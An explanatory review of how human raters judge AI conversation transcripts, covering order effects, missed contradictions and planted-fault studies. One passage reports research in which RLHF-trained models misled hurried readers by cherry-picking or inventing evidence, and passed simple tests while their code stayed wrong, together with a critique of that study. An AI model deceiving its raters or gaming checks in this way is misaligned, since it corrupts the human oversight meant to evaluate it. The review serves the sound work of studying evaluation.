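| A hidden test transcript with a known answer | Mistakes on that type of fault, and drift if such tests continue throughout the project | Other types of fault, or subtler versions of the same one |
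| Time spent | Answers that come too quickly for the rater to have read the text | Leaving the page open, or reading without thinking |
| The same transcript again later | Answers that change | Making the same mistake both times |

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used attention checks in *ConVAWG*, a study of AI-generated dialogues about abuse. For each check, raters had to follow an on-screen instruction to flag a quoted message. Of the 12 people who started, the researchers excluded two for failing more than two checks or not finishing.

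Raters also scored each scenario as a whole after reading all its dialogues, an average of 31 dialogues with 15 turns each, or about 465 turns. Flagging a quoted message shows that a rater read the instruction and found the message, but not that they still remembered the early dialogues after reading the last one, or the early turns of a long conversation by its end.

To test memory, a researcher could wait until the rater has submitted a score for the trip-planning transcript and then ask what the user said about the father. Asking earlier would hint that the stairs matter. Asking afterwards may still make the rater read later transcripts more carefully, so it would be best to save the question for the last transcript of a session.

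Response times can show that a rater didn't read the whole conversation. At 240 words a minute, a 3,000-word transcript takes 12.5 minutes to read, so a rater who answers after three minutes has probably skipped most of it. But spending enough time doesn't prove that a rater was paying attention.

Hidden test transcripts can measure tiredness directly if they are spread throughout a session, but a project needs many of them. Suppose raters catch 90% of planted faults in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 200 test results from each half of the day. One person can't read that many long transcripts, but 40 raters could each read five in the morning and five in the afternoon. The results would show whether the group gets worse over the day, but not which raters do.

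## Do the last and most striking turns count for too much?

A rater can pay attention throughout a transcript and still give some turns more weight than others. In the trip-planning conversation, the church tower comes in turn 6 and the excellent rainy-day plan in turn 8. A rater who gives the whole conversation a 4 may have decided that the good plan outweighs the tower's stairs, or may just have remembered the plan best when choosing a rating.

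People show a primacy effect when they give extra weight to the first items in a series, and a recency effect when they give extra weight to the last. According to the peak-end rule, people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its final one. Its length hardly changes their judgment, which is called duration neglect. These ideas come from experiments on personality descriptions and physical pain, so it isn't obvious that they hold for transcripts.

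### First words and last minutes

In *Forming impressions of personality*, Asch (1946) read people a list of six traits and asked them to describe the person. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone whose problems got in the way of their abilities. Asch then gave a new group of 24 both lists, starting with the one that opens with "envious", and 14 said their impression changed.

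Asch thought people remembered the later words but interpreted them in light of the first ones, so "impulsive" sounded like a good quality in one list and a bad one in the other. Similarly, a long answer in a transcript may look thorough if the assistant started well and padded if it started badly.

Asch also tried a list of mostly good traits that ended abruptly with "evasive". The results were less clear, because some people played down the last word or left it out, while others let it overturn their whole impression. A bizarre final reply might likewise divide raters, with some dismissing it as a glitch and others rethinking everything before it.

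The basic primacy effect seems to be real but modest. *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a later study that found a small effect.

Daniel Kahneman, Donald Redelmeier and their colleagues did the classic work on endings. In one trial of a 1993 experiment, 32 men held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. When the men had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, which included all the pain of the shorter trial and more but ended with milder pain.

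In 1996 Redelmeier and Kahneman reported on 154 patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later ratings of the whole procedure followed the worst moment and the last three minutes. The length, which ranged from four minutes to over an hour, made little difference. In 2003, a randomized trial of 682 patients tested the effect of a milder ending. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which added some mild discomfort. These patients rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 instead of 4.9 on a ten-point scale.

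The peak-end rule has done worse in some other settings. In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, people rated sequences of four or seven items overall, and the unweighted average of the items predicted these ratings best. The last item predicted them about as well in some of the longer sequences, but only because it was close to the average. *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation* used series of numbers and also found that the unweighted average was the best predictor for the group as a whole. *Experienced and remembered pleasure for meals* reports duration neglect but hardly any effect of the peak or the end.

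Unlike the experiences in the pain studies, a conversation can have both a best and a worst moment, so it is unclear which one should count as the peak. If the replies in the trip-planning conversation deserve 4, 4, 1 and 5, their mean is 3.5. The average of the worst reply and the last is 3, but the average of the best reply and the last is 5. The most striking turn may also not be the most serious one. The suggestion to watch the sunset from a tower reads pleasantly, so a rater who mainly remembers striking turns may recall a rude remark elsewhere and forget the stairs.

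### Why a running judgment can favour the end

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a belief-adjustment model that tries to predict when the first items will win and when the last ones will. The person starts with a belief and moves it a little with each new piece of evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) sets out the rule, which amounts to

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ (sₖ − R)

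Cₖ is the belief after the k-th piece of evidence, sₖ is the strength of that piece, R is the neutral point, and wₖ is how far the person moves.

One of the model's two versions is for deciding whether a claim is true, such as "this assistant is reliable". Belief runs from 0 to 1, evidence runs from −1 to 1, and R is 0. For negative evidence, w equals the current belief, so the same evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. For positive evidence, w equals the distance from the current belief to 1.

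Suppose a rater starts with a belief of 0.5 and reads a good reply (0.4) and then a bad one (−0.4). The belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 and then falls to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58. The order of the replies therefore determines whether the rater ends up doubtful or fairly confident. The gap between the two results is always the product of the two strengths (here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), whatever the starting belief. But two good replies of 0.4 and 0.2 lead to 0.76 in either order.

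The model therefore predicts that people will give more weight to later evidence when the evidence is mixed, and that this recency effect will be stronger when the good evidence is very good and the bad evidence is very bad. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed both predictions. The recency effect persisted even after participants received training to help them understand the task.

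The other version is for estimates, and a score from 1 to 5 is closer to this case. R is now the rater's current impression, so each turn pulls the impression towards its own quality:

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ (sₖ − Cₖ₋₁)

If w stays at 0.2, each new turn supplies a fifth of the impression, and the weight of everything earlier is multiplied by 0.8. To arrive at the plain mean, the rater would have to lower w with each turn, to a half for the second, a third for the third and a tenth for the tenth. A rater who reacts as strongly to the tenth turn as to the fifth will overweight the end without intending to.

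Suppose ten of an assistant's turns all deserve a 4, except for one that deserves a 1. If we ignore any impression from before the first turn and scale the weights to add up to 1, a turn that lies j steps back from the end has the weight

0.8ʲ / (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹) = 0.8ʲ / 4.46

If the bad turn comes last, it has 22% of the weight and brings the score down to 3.33. If it comes second, it has less than 4% of the weight and the score is 3.89. The plain mean is 3.7 in both cases. The table shows how the gap depends on the factor.

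| Weight shrinks per step back by a factor of | Weight of the last turn | Score if the bad turn is last | Score if the bad turn is second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain mean) | 10% | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 3.54 | 3.80 |
| 0.8 | 22% | 3.33 | 3.89 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.50 | 3.99 |

With a factor of 0.8, the last 20 turns of a 100-turn conversation would have 99% of the weight in the rater's judgment. Nobody seems to have measured the factor for transcripts that long, and Hogarth and Einhorn didn't expect it to stay constant.

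### Judging as you go or once at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for mixed evidence depend on how long the series is, how complicated the items are, and when the person has to answer.

| | Short series, simple items | Short series, complex items | Long series |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer after every item | Recency | Recency | A pull towards primacy |
| One answer at the end | Primacy | Recency | A pull towards primacy |

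The short series had up to about a dozen items and the long ones had 17 or more. When people answer once about a few simple items, they anchor on the first item and adjust too little for the later ones. With complex items, keeping everything in mind until the end is too hard, so people update their view as they go and the last items count most. In a long series, people get tired or settled in their view and react less to each new item, so the early items count more.

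Because a transcript is complex material, the model predicts recency for a ten-turn conversation, meaning that later turns influence the judgment more than earlier ones, whether or not the rater scores each turn. For a hundred-turn conversation, it predicts only a shift toward earlier turns, so either the early or the late turns could have more influence overall.

The evidence supports Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for step-by-step judgments better than their prediction for final judgments. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Some participants judged the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final estimate averaged 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did. The others gave estimates only after each complete set, and the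 order made no significant difference for them. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency there too, because a legal case is a complex task.

Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a set as a whole build a coherent story from it, and that the order in which they learn its parts matters less. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set one piece at a time and the second as a block, and the order again had no significant effect. But the estimates were 5.3 points higher when the prosecution came last, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test, of about −4 to 15 points, so the study could not rule out a sizeable recency effect.

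*Number averaging behavior* (1970) cites earlier work that found primacy mainly when people gave one final evaluation. When they had to evaluate, recall or even pronounce each word as it came, the effect disappeared or turned into recency. However, the meta-analysis in *Predicting Serial Position Effects* concludes that its results undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. It identifies the amount of information, reliance on recall and accountability as conditions that probably matter.

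Delay can also affect whether earlier or later material counts for more. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell rearranged the transcript of a damages trial so that each side's case formed one block. The second side had the advantage when people read its block a week after the first and gave their opinion immediately, but the first side had the advantage when people read both blocks together and gave their opinion a week later. Transcript raters usually read the whole conversation in one sitting and score it immediately, so neither condition matches their work exactly.

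The rating form may cause some of the recency effect in annotation projects. Many projects ask raters to mark every turn before they score the whole conversation. This encourages careful reading, but it also makes raters judge step by step, the kind of judgment in which recency effects appear most reliably.

### What the dialogue studies found

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, collected marks for single replies and a final score from the same people, as part of a comparison of five rating methods. Crowdworkers chatted with one of four chatbots from before ChatGPT, three of them versions of BlenderBot, for six turns a side. They marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities. The researchers then fitted

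Final score = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b₆m₆

where mᵢ is the average of the three marks for reply i. The coefficients were generally larger for the later replies, which Smith and colleagues describe as a possible recency bias.

That caution is right, because larger coefficients could have other causes. The first replies were mostly greetings and pleasantries, which reveal little about a chatbot's quality, so a fair rater would also give them little weight. Raters also marked the last reply moments before giving the final score, so a passing irritation could have lowered both. And with roughly 70 final scores per chatbot, the six coefficients were estimated from only about 270 conversations, so each one is fairly uncertain.

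These crowdworkers were also rating their own conversations, whereas *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) used outside raters. Five crowdworkers read each of 40 film recommendation dialogues from ReDial. They rated three of the recommender's replies, then rated the whole dialogue on a new page and couldn't go back. A suggestion that the user accepted in the final turn counted for more in the overall rating than the earlier turns did, though the paper gives no figure for how much more.

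The comments that raters wrote after each dialogue to justify their overall rating are more informative. Of the 200 comments, 10.8% mentioned success in the last interaction, and one said that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end". The raters judged 53.5% of dialogues inefficient, meaning that the recommender had not made a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges, but 64% of those still counted as satisfactory. This looks a bit like duration neglect, although a few extra messages about films may not have bothered the user much.

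The conversational-search study by Chu and colleagues, in which human helpers looked things up for users, found the opposite pattern. They predicted a user's satisfaction with a whole dialogue from a weighted sum of the grades for its turns, and let the weight depend on position t:

wₜ = λ · exp(a(t − τ)²) / Σᵤ exp(a(u − τ)²) + (1 − λ)/n

Depending on a and τ, the weights in the first part can rise towards the end, fall from the start, or peak or dip in the middle. The second part gives all n turns equal weight. The predictions were best when the early turns had more weight.

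These dialogues were very short, with about three turns by the helper. The user usually opened with a question, so the first reply often contained the main answer and the rest could be follow-ups or thanks. The early turns may have counted for more because more happened in them. Weighting turns by position also made little practical difference. Given two dialogues from the same user, a plain mean of the user's own turn grades picked the more satisfying one 86.6% of the time, and a weighted mean did so 87.8% of the time. With outside annotators' grades, the figures were 66.5% and 68.0%.

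Chu and colleagues also let the weights depend on the grade itself. The predictions improved when high grades had more weight, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the worst moments dominated people's judgments. The researchers suspect that the annotators' low grades were less trustworthy. However, when two annotators agreed and a third gave a lower grade, discussion often moved the group towards the lower grade. Moves towards a higher grade were less common. Someone who has seen a problem can point it out, and the others may then find it hard to ignore. So a bad turn may have a lot of influence once raters discuss it, even if it has little influence on their separate scores.

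There is little evidence about current assistants. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) uses a relevant method. It predicts people's happiness after a chat from how much more positive or negative each of their messages was than expected, with a separate weight for each position in the conversation. The model was fitted only on chats but also predicted happiness after writing in a journal, with a correlation of 0.47. But this is a study of mood, and a user can leave a chat happier with a flawed plan. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) looks at how people's confidence in an AI partner changes from one outcome to the next, and cites research in which people gave the latest outcome too much weight. People in that setting learn from results, which transcript raters often never see.

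### When the end deserves more weight

Giving more weight to the end of a conversation can be correct. If a user wants a program that runs, and the assistant gets it working in turn 30 after several failed attempts, that last turn contains most of what the user wanted. In their 2022 study, Siro and colleagues defined task completion as making suggestions that the user finally accepts, so an outside rater who follows this definition has to look at the end.

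Web search gives a related reason for the ending to count more. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) describes earlier work in which measures that give recent queries more weight tracked user satisfaction better than other session measures. It also notes that a user who is satisfied after a few queries may not need any more. People often stop when they have found what they want, so the last query tends to be the one that worked, but they also stop when they give up. Either way, the ending reflects the outcome, so a measure that uses it will do well even if nobody's memory is biased.

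But the tone of an ending is a different thing from its outcome. *Tartan* (2018) describes a chatbot built for the Alexa Prize, whose rules said it had to stop immediately when Amazon's software detected that the user wanted to leave. The developers added a script for other cases, in which the bot asked whether the user wanted to stop and then exchanged pleasantries. They suspected that a positive goodbye made the whole conversation seem better. If they were right, a developer could raise ratings by polishing the farewell and leaving everything else alone. (Comparing ratings after the two kinds of ending wouldn't settle the matter, because a user who leaves abruptly may already be annoyed.)

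A good outcome can also hide a mistake that mattered at the time. Suppose an assistant states the wrong dose of a medicine in turn 4 and the right one in turn 12. Someone who reads the transcript in five minutes sees a problem that the assistant fixed, but the user may have taken the wrong dose before the correction. In a safety review, the early mistake should count in full.

Whether raters are wrong to give the last turns more weight depends on what the score is for. If a company wants to predict whether users will come back, it needs to know how they remember the conversation, and an outside rater with the same bias towards the end might predict that better than one who weighs every turn equally. If the company wants to measure how often an assistant gives wrong information, a mistake should count the same wherever it occurs. Many rating forms use wording such as "How good was this conversation?",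 which raters can reasonably read either way.

### Moving the same fault

Existing dialogue studies can't separate these explanations because they use conversations without altering them. An experiment that put the same fault in different turns and kept the outcome the same would separate them. (*DialFork*, described in the next section, also has ratings by the position of the fault.) *Out of sight, out of mind?* did something similar with sequences of shopping items. People rated a sequence as more environmentally friendly when its green items came at the end rather than the beginning. The items were the same in both cases, so the outcome can't explain the difference.

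Conversations are harder to rearrange than shopping because most replies depend on earlier ones, so the researchers would need independent requests. A user planning a trip could ask for a museum's opening hours, the total price of three train tickets, the weather in May and so on, in any order. The reply about the tickets would give the wrong total, and it would come second of ten for some raters and ninth for others. The tenth reply would always be the same correct itinerary, with the right total, followed by the same thanks from the user.

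Suppose each reply's weight is 0.8 times that of the reply after it, and nine of the ten replies deserve a 4. A faulty reply that deserves a 1 would then bring the average score to 3.89 if it came second and 3.46 if it came ninth. If scores vary by about one point from rater to rater, detecting that gap with 80% probability takes about 87 raters per version. The experiment should use several different conversations, because the result for one could depend on its details.

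A lower score for the late fault could still mean that more raters noticed it. To test this, the researchers could point out the wrong sum to half of the raters before they score the conversation. If those raters still give the late fault a lower score than the early one, they are giving it more weight because it comes late. If they score the two the same, the other raters had been missing the early fault, and telling them to weigh all turns equally wouldn't help.

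The same material could test the effect of the rating form. Half of the raters would mark every reply before giving an overall score, and the other half would give only the overall score. If Qiao and Lagnado's result carries over to transcripts, the gap should be larger for the raters who mark every reply. In that case, a project could collect marks and overall scores from different people.

A last variation would keep the fault in the same place but change the outcome, with the final itinerary repeating the wrong total in some versions and correcting it in others. Raters should score the uncorrected version lower, because it leaves the user with too little money for the tickets. If that difference is large and the effect of the fault's position is small, the weight raters give to the end mostly reflects good judgment.

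## Do raters notice contradictions and forgotten instructions?

A rater who gives the trip-planning conversation a 5 may think the church tower doesn't matter much, or may never have noticed the problem. To notice and report it, the rater has to:

1. read in turn 1 that the father can't climb stairs
2. remember this until turn 6, or go back and find it
3. connect it with the tower
4. judge that a spiral staircase breaks the instruction
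5. report the problem through a score, a mark or a comment.

If reporting a fault takes five independent steps, a rater who succeeds at each 90% of the time would report it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Raters have much less to do if someone tells them what to look for. A rater asked "Did the assistant suggest a place with stairs, against the user's instructions?" only needs to find the suggestion, because the question already includes the instruction and says that such a suggestion would break it. So confirming a fault they were told about doesn't show that raters would have noticed it by themselves.

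### Readers miss contradictions even when they look for them

Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, tested a situation between these two. Participants knew they had to look for contradictions, but not where any were. They read 20 short stories and judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In one story, the characters see men playing a card game, and a later sentence refers to the men playing chess. About 70 words of unrelated background separate the two passages. Each story has about 16 sentences, or just under 200 words.

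In all three experiments, participants missed at least 40% of the contradictions. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers excluded people who failed too many attention checks (37 of the 230 recruits in the first experiment).

Forgetting may not be the main explanation either. Frick and Schüler describe a 2023 study by Murray Singer and colleagues in which people missed nearly half of the contradictions in similar stories. In an earlier experiment with the same stories, readers slowed down at the contradictory sentences. This suggests that the earlier passage still influenced them somewhat, and that people can react to a contradiction without becoming aware of it.

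According to one theory of reading, each sentence automatically brings related earlier information to mind, and the reader checks whether the two roughly match, moving on once the text seems coherent enough. Men playing chess are a fairly good match for men playing cards, so a reader might not notice if a text switches between them. A church tower likewise fits a request for somewhere to watch the sunset, so a rater might accept it without thinking about the stairs.

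Noticing a contradiction still depends on memory. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* points out that a reader can't detect a conflict if the earlier information is no longer available. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* cites evidence that conflicts are harder to notice when the two statements aren't next to each other. Both papers are about children, but adults who read a 100-turn transcript face the same problem on a larger scale.

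Pictures did not make the contradictions in the stories easier to notice. When a later sentence contradicted only a picture, people missed even more. Raters of conversations with images, or of agent runs with screenshots, might therefore miss more contradictions than raters who only read text.

These experiments may underestimate what transcript raters can do, because the contradictions concerned trivial details, such as a card game, which are less memorable than a father who can't climb stairs. But transcript raters usually have to judge other things besides consistency, which could make them miss more contradictions.

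### Experts and people in a hurry

Scientific peer review is closer to ordinary rating, since reviewers judge a paper as a whole without being told which faults to look for. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, who on average reported about three of the errors or slightly fewer. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

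Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws can already reject the paper and has little reason to list seven more. Raters may also stop listing faults once they have decided to give a conversation a 2, so projects that need a complete list should ask raters for one.

Time limits can make it impossible for raters to read the whole text. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 experienced readers a story, a question about it and two possible answers. A language model had chosen one answer and written an argument for it. The readers earned twice as much if they picked the correct answer, but they had only three minutes to decide. An average story, at about 5,000 tokens, takes more than 15 minutes to read.

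The readers accepted 41% to 47% of the model's wrong answers, compared with the 50% they would have accepted by tossing a coin. They accepted 65% to 70% after the researchers trained the model further with rewards based on human judgments. The model had learned to support its wrong answers by cherry-picking evidence from the story or inventing it. Readers can't tell that a quotation is false if they don't have time to find the relevant passage.

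Ten students with Python experience also judged programs, taking up to ten minutes on each. They could write and run their own tests, but in a pilot they averaged only 2.4 simple tests per program. After the researchers trained the model to pass simple tests like these, the students' overall error rate rose from 31% to 46%. Raters who always check for the same few faults can miss others, especially if developers train the model on those raters' judgments.

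*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) raises a serious objection to the training results. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not see the story at all. The critics fixed these problems in one training setup and also switched to a newer model. The model's accuracy then rose to 72%, and it no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

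The replication did not repeat the part with human readers. The original study is therefore weak evidence that normal training makes models more misleading. It is better evidence about hurried readers, who did little better than chance at rejecting wrong answers even before the disputed training.

### Thirty raters and a known fault

Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DialFork*, planted faults in conversations and tested whether people could find them. Two language models acted out tasks such as booking a hotel or reporting bank fraud, with one playing the assistant and following a prescribed list of steps. The researchers then reran each conversation, keeping it the same until they gave the assistant an extra instruction. The first turn at which the two versions differ, called the divergence point, came at the start of the conversation or about a quarter, half or three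 quarters of the way through.

From then on, the assistant misbehaved in one of four ways. It followed the steps for a different task; repeated, skipped or mixed up steps; pursued another goal, such as collecting feedback; or kept to its task but took on a competing habit, such as confirming every detail.

Thirty volunteers judged 428 conversations from five tasks, 342 of them faulty and 86 clean. None of the volunteers had helped build the dataset, and nobody saw two versions of the same conversation. The prescribed steps stayed on screen throughout.

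The volunteers answered in three stages and couldn't change earlier answers. They first rated from 0 to 100 how well the assistant followed the steps, without knowing whether the conversation contained a planted fault. They then read a description of an extra instruction and said whether the assistant had carried it out. If they answered "yes" or "partly", they clicked on the first turn where it did so. Finally, the researchers revealed the divergence point and asked whether the assistant had followed the steps until then. In 95% of cases, the volunteers said it had or mostly had.

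The description in the second stage was sometimes a foil, meaning it described a fault that wasn't in the transcript. The researchers used foils for all the clean conversations and about a fifth of the faulty ones. Without foils, a volunteer who always said yes would have got a perfect score.

| Description shown to the rater | Confirmed | d′ compared with true faults |
|---|---|---|
| The true fault | 91% | |
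| A foil, on a clean conversation | 8% | 2.75 |
| A foil, on a faulty conversation | 45% | 1.47 |

The 91% is the hit rate, and the other two percentages are false alarm rates. The measure d′ ("d-prime") from signal detection theory combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For foils on clean conversations, d′ is 1.34 − (−1.41) = 2.75. For foils on faulty conversations, it is 1.34 − (−0.13) = 1.47.

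In the theory, each transcript gives the rater some amount of evidence for the described fault, and the rater says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. The amount varies from case to case, and d′ is the distance between the average for transcripts with the fault and the average for those without it. A d′ of zero means that raters can't tell the two kinds of transcript apart. Saying yes more readily raises both hits and false alarms, so it doesn't raise d′ by itself.

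A d′ of 2.75 is very good. A rater who saw a true case and a foil side by side would pick the true one about 97% of the time. With a d′ of 1.47, the figure would be 85%. (The samples leave some uncertainty, with 95% intervals of roughly 2.3 to 3.2 and 1.1 to 1.8.)

The volunteers were therefore very good at telling a faulty conversation from a clean one, but less good at telling which fault it had. If they used the same threshold throughout, and we score the average foil on a clean conversation as 0 and the average true fault as 2.75, the average foil on a faulty conversation scores 1.28. So when a conversation had a different fault from the one described, the volunteers saw nearly half as much evidence for the described fault as when it was really there.

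Some of those false alarms were reasonable, though. If the assistant followed the steps for another task and was described as choosing its actions inconsistently, "partly" is a fair answer, but the researchers counted it as a confirmation.

When faults are rare, an 8% false alarm rate can make most confirmations wrong. Suppose raters check 1,000 conversations for one particular fault, and 50 contain it. At these rates, they would correctly confirm the fault in about 46 conversations and wrongly confirm it in 76 of the other 950, so fewer than four in ten confirmations would be right. Having a second rater check the confirmed cases would remove many of the mistakes, if the two raters' errors are independent.

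### How much did they notice without the description?

The first-stage ratings are this study's closest measure of whether people notice faults unprompted. When the same volunteer rated a clean and a faulty conversation from the same task, the clean one got the higher score in 94% of pairs, so volunteers had usually seen that something was wrong before they read any description. But the question was specifically about the prescribed steps, which were on the screen, so volunteers did not have to remember any instruction or decide what to check.

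Ratings were lower when the fault started earlier. For the three types of fault that broke the prescribed procedure, ratings averaged 14, 19, 41 and 58 across the four starting positions, from earliest to latest, compared with 94 for clean conversations. The assistant kept misbehaving until the end, so an earlier fault also meant more bad turns. Although the pattern looks like the opposite of a recency effect, the results can't show how much weight raters would give to the same single mistake in different places.

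The volunteers were also good at finding where a fault began. Among the faults they confirmed, they chose the exact divergence point in 67% of cases and came within one assistant turn of it in 77%. Counting the faults they missed, they confirmed a fault and placed it within one turn about 70% of the time. Nearly all the other answers were too late, sometimes because the assistant's next step was the same with or without the extra instruction.

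Raters agreed more on where the fault began (Krippendorff's alpha 0.84) than on the overall score (0.66). In other studies, too, agreement is highest when raters can point to a passage.

Performance did not decline as the volunteers worked. They placed the onset within one turn of its true position in 77% of cases in the first third of their conversations, 84% in the middle third and 76% in the last. Over the same thirds, their hit rate went from 92% to 86% to 96%, and their false alarm rate fell from 33% to 22% to 17%. But they worked for only about 25 minutes on average and learned the true divergence point after each faulty conversation, so these results are weak evidence of how people would perform over a full day of rating without feedback.

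The conversations were also easy to judge. Clean ones averaged about 15 turns and faulty ones 21, and the average conversation in the full dataset had fewer than 300 words. The volunteers took a median of 1.4 minutes for all three stages. The assistant usually had many turns to show the fault, and the simulated user sometimes reacted to it. In one simplified example from the paper, the assistant announces a booking without asking which apartment the user wants to view, and the user replies "What?! Which one?!" In the trip-planning conversation, by contrast, the user never objects to the tower, and the assistant makes the mistake only once.

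### Finding where a long run went wrong

Hu and colleagues found that annotators can agree closely on whether a long agent run succeeded. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 22 graduate students in computer science the harder task of diagnosing failed runs. The students read complete records, averaging 156 steps, and named the role responsible for each failure (such as planner or verifier) and the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. Diagnosing each run typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

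At least two students independently annotated 294 of the runs, giving 310 pairs of answers. The students in a pair named the same role 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, they chose steps more than 20 apart.

Only 31 of the 185 pairs that chose different steps were within five steps of each other, so most of the disagreements were not small differences about where the same error began. Two students chose the same step 59% of the time when they blamed the same role, but only 4% of the time when they blamed different roles. Half of the pairs that blamed different roles were at least 42 steps apart, and these students seem to have had different explanations of the failure.

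In one benchmark run, for example, several agents plan a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200, and one of them records a lodging price of $317 per night as the total for two nights. A verifier approves the budget, and a manager later corrects a different sum without noticing the lodging error. Flights and lodging alone actually cost $1,230. An annotator could blame the agent that misread the price or the verifier that should have caught it. Under the written rules, the first error is the one to blame, but the annotator still has to find it among 223 steps. The price in the search result also isn't labelled as per night or total, so the annotator needs to know the benchmark's own pricing rule to spot the conflict.

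The table compares this work with the *DialFork* study.

| | *DialFork* | *LongRCA Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15 to 21 turns | 156 steps |
| What raters knew | The prescribed steps and a description of the fault | The task, and that the run had failed |
| What they had to find | The first turn where the described behaviour appears | The earliest decisive error that nobody repaired |
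| Time per item | Median 1.4 minutes | Typically 30 to 40 minutes |
| Agreement on the place | 88% of pairs within one turn | 40% of pairs on the same step, 50% within five steps |

Length probably does not explain the whole gap. Finding the cause of a failure is harder than finding where a described behaviour starts, and would probably be harder even in a record of 20 steps. Zhang and colleagues also warn that systems record events at different levels of detail, so the number of steps is not a controlled measure of difficulty.

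Practice may help raters agree. In a calibration round on 100 runs, the students chose the same step in 24.7% of pairs, compared with 40.3% later. The definition of the error stayed the same, but the later runs were different and may have been easier, which could explain some of the improvement.

Two experts settled the disagreements to produce the final labels, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs because of problems such as unresolved ambiguity. The resulting labels are probably better than one student working alone would have produced, but they look more certain than the original answers were. When someone uses them to test an automatic judge, some of the judge's "errors" are likely to be defensible alternatives.

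### How people labelled contradictions

Datasets of contradictions provide more evidence, although they were built to train automatic detectors rather than to study people. For the DECODE dataset, described in *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers continued short human conversations so that the last message contradicted an earlier one, and marked the messages involved. They first had to pass a test with five dialogues, and each could write at most 20 examples.

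Three other people then checked about 6,300 of the 17,713 contradictions. All three confirmed the contradiction in 65% of cases, two did in 19%, one did in 8%, and none did in the remaining 8%. On average, a checker confirmed 81% of the contradictions that writers had deliberately created.

If every example had been equally clear and the checkers had erred independently, all three would have confirmed only 53% of the examples and rejected fewer than 1%. Both real figures are higher, so some examples must have been much clearer than others. The writers may have failed to produce a contradiction in the examples that nobody confirmed. For instance, someone who says they love dogs and later complains about a neighbour's dog hasn't necessarily contradicted themselves.

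The researchers used only contradictions that all three checkers had confirmed in their final tests. They argue from this agreement that people can quickly identify such contradictions, but selecting examples this way makes it impossible to tell from the test set how many contradictions people would miss. The checkers also knew which message to examine, so their task was more like confirming a described fault than noticing one.

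The same paper includes conversations between people and pre-ChatGPT bots. People marked contradictions as they chatted, and in some conversations they were instructed to provoke contradictions. Only 381 of 8,933 messages were labelled as contradictions. The true number may be higher, because any that people overlooked would probably have stayed unlabelled. The weak consistency ratings from Finch and colleagues' users give some reason to suspect this.

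*CDConv* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) is a Chinese dataset of 11,660 conversations, each with only two messages from the user and two from the bot. Annotators first practised on 50 conversations and received feedback. Two people then labelled each conversation, and if they disagreed, a third joined them to reach a consensus. The researchers also checked 100 conversations from each batch and sent work back until 95% passed. These are sensible precautions, but the paper doesn't report how often the first two annotators agreed.

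Some of the examples show why raters need the user's messages too. In one, a user asks which animals the bot likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". The user then asks which animals it dislikes, and it says it dislikes cats but likes all the others. A rater who hasn't seen the first question can't tell that the two answers contradict each other.

In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues read 200 longer conversations with two Chinese chatbots, which averaged about 30 turns (a turn here is probably a user message and its reply) and contained roughly one contradiction each. Thirty replies make 435 pairs, of which perhaps only one would conflict. In the final dataset, each conversation has only one pair. Good labels on such short conversations show that people can recognize a contradiction when both halves are in front of them, but not that they can find those halves in a long conversation.

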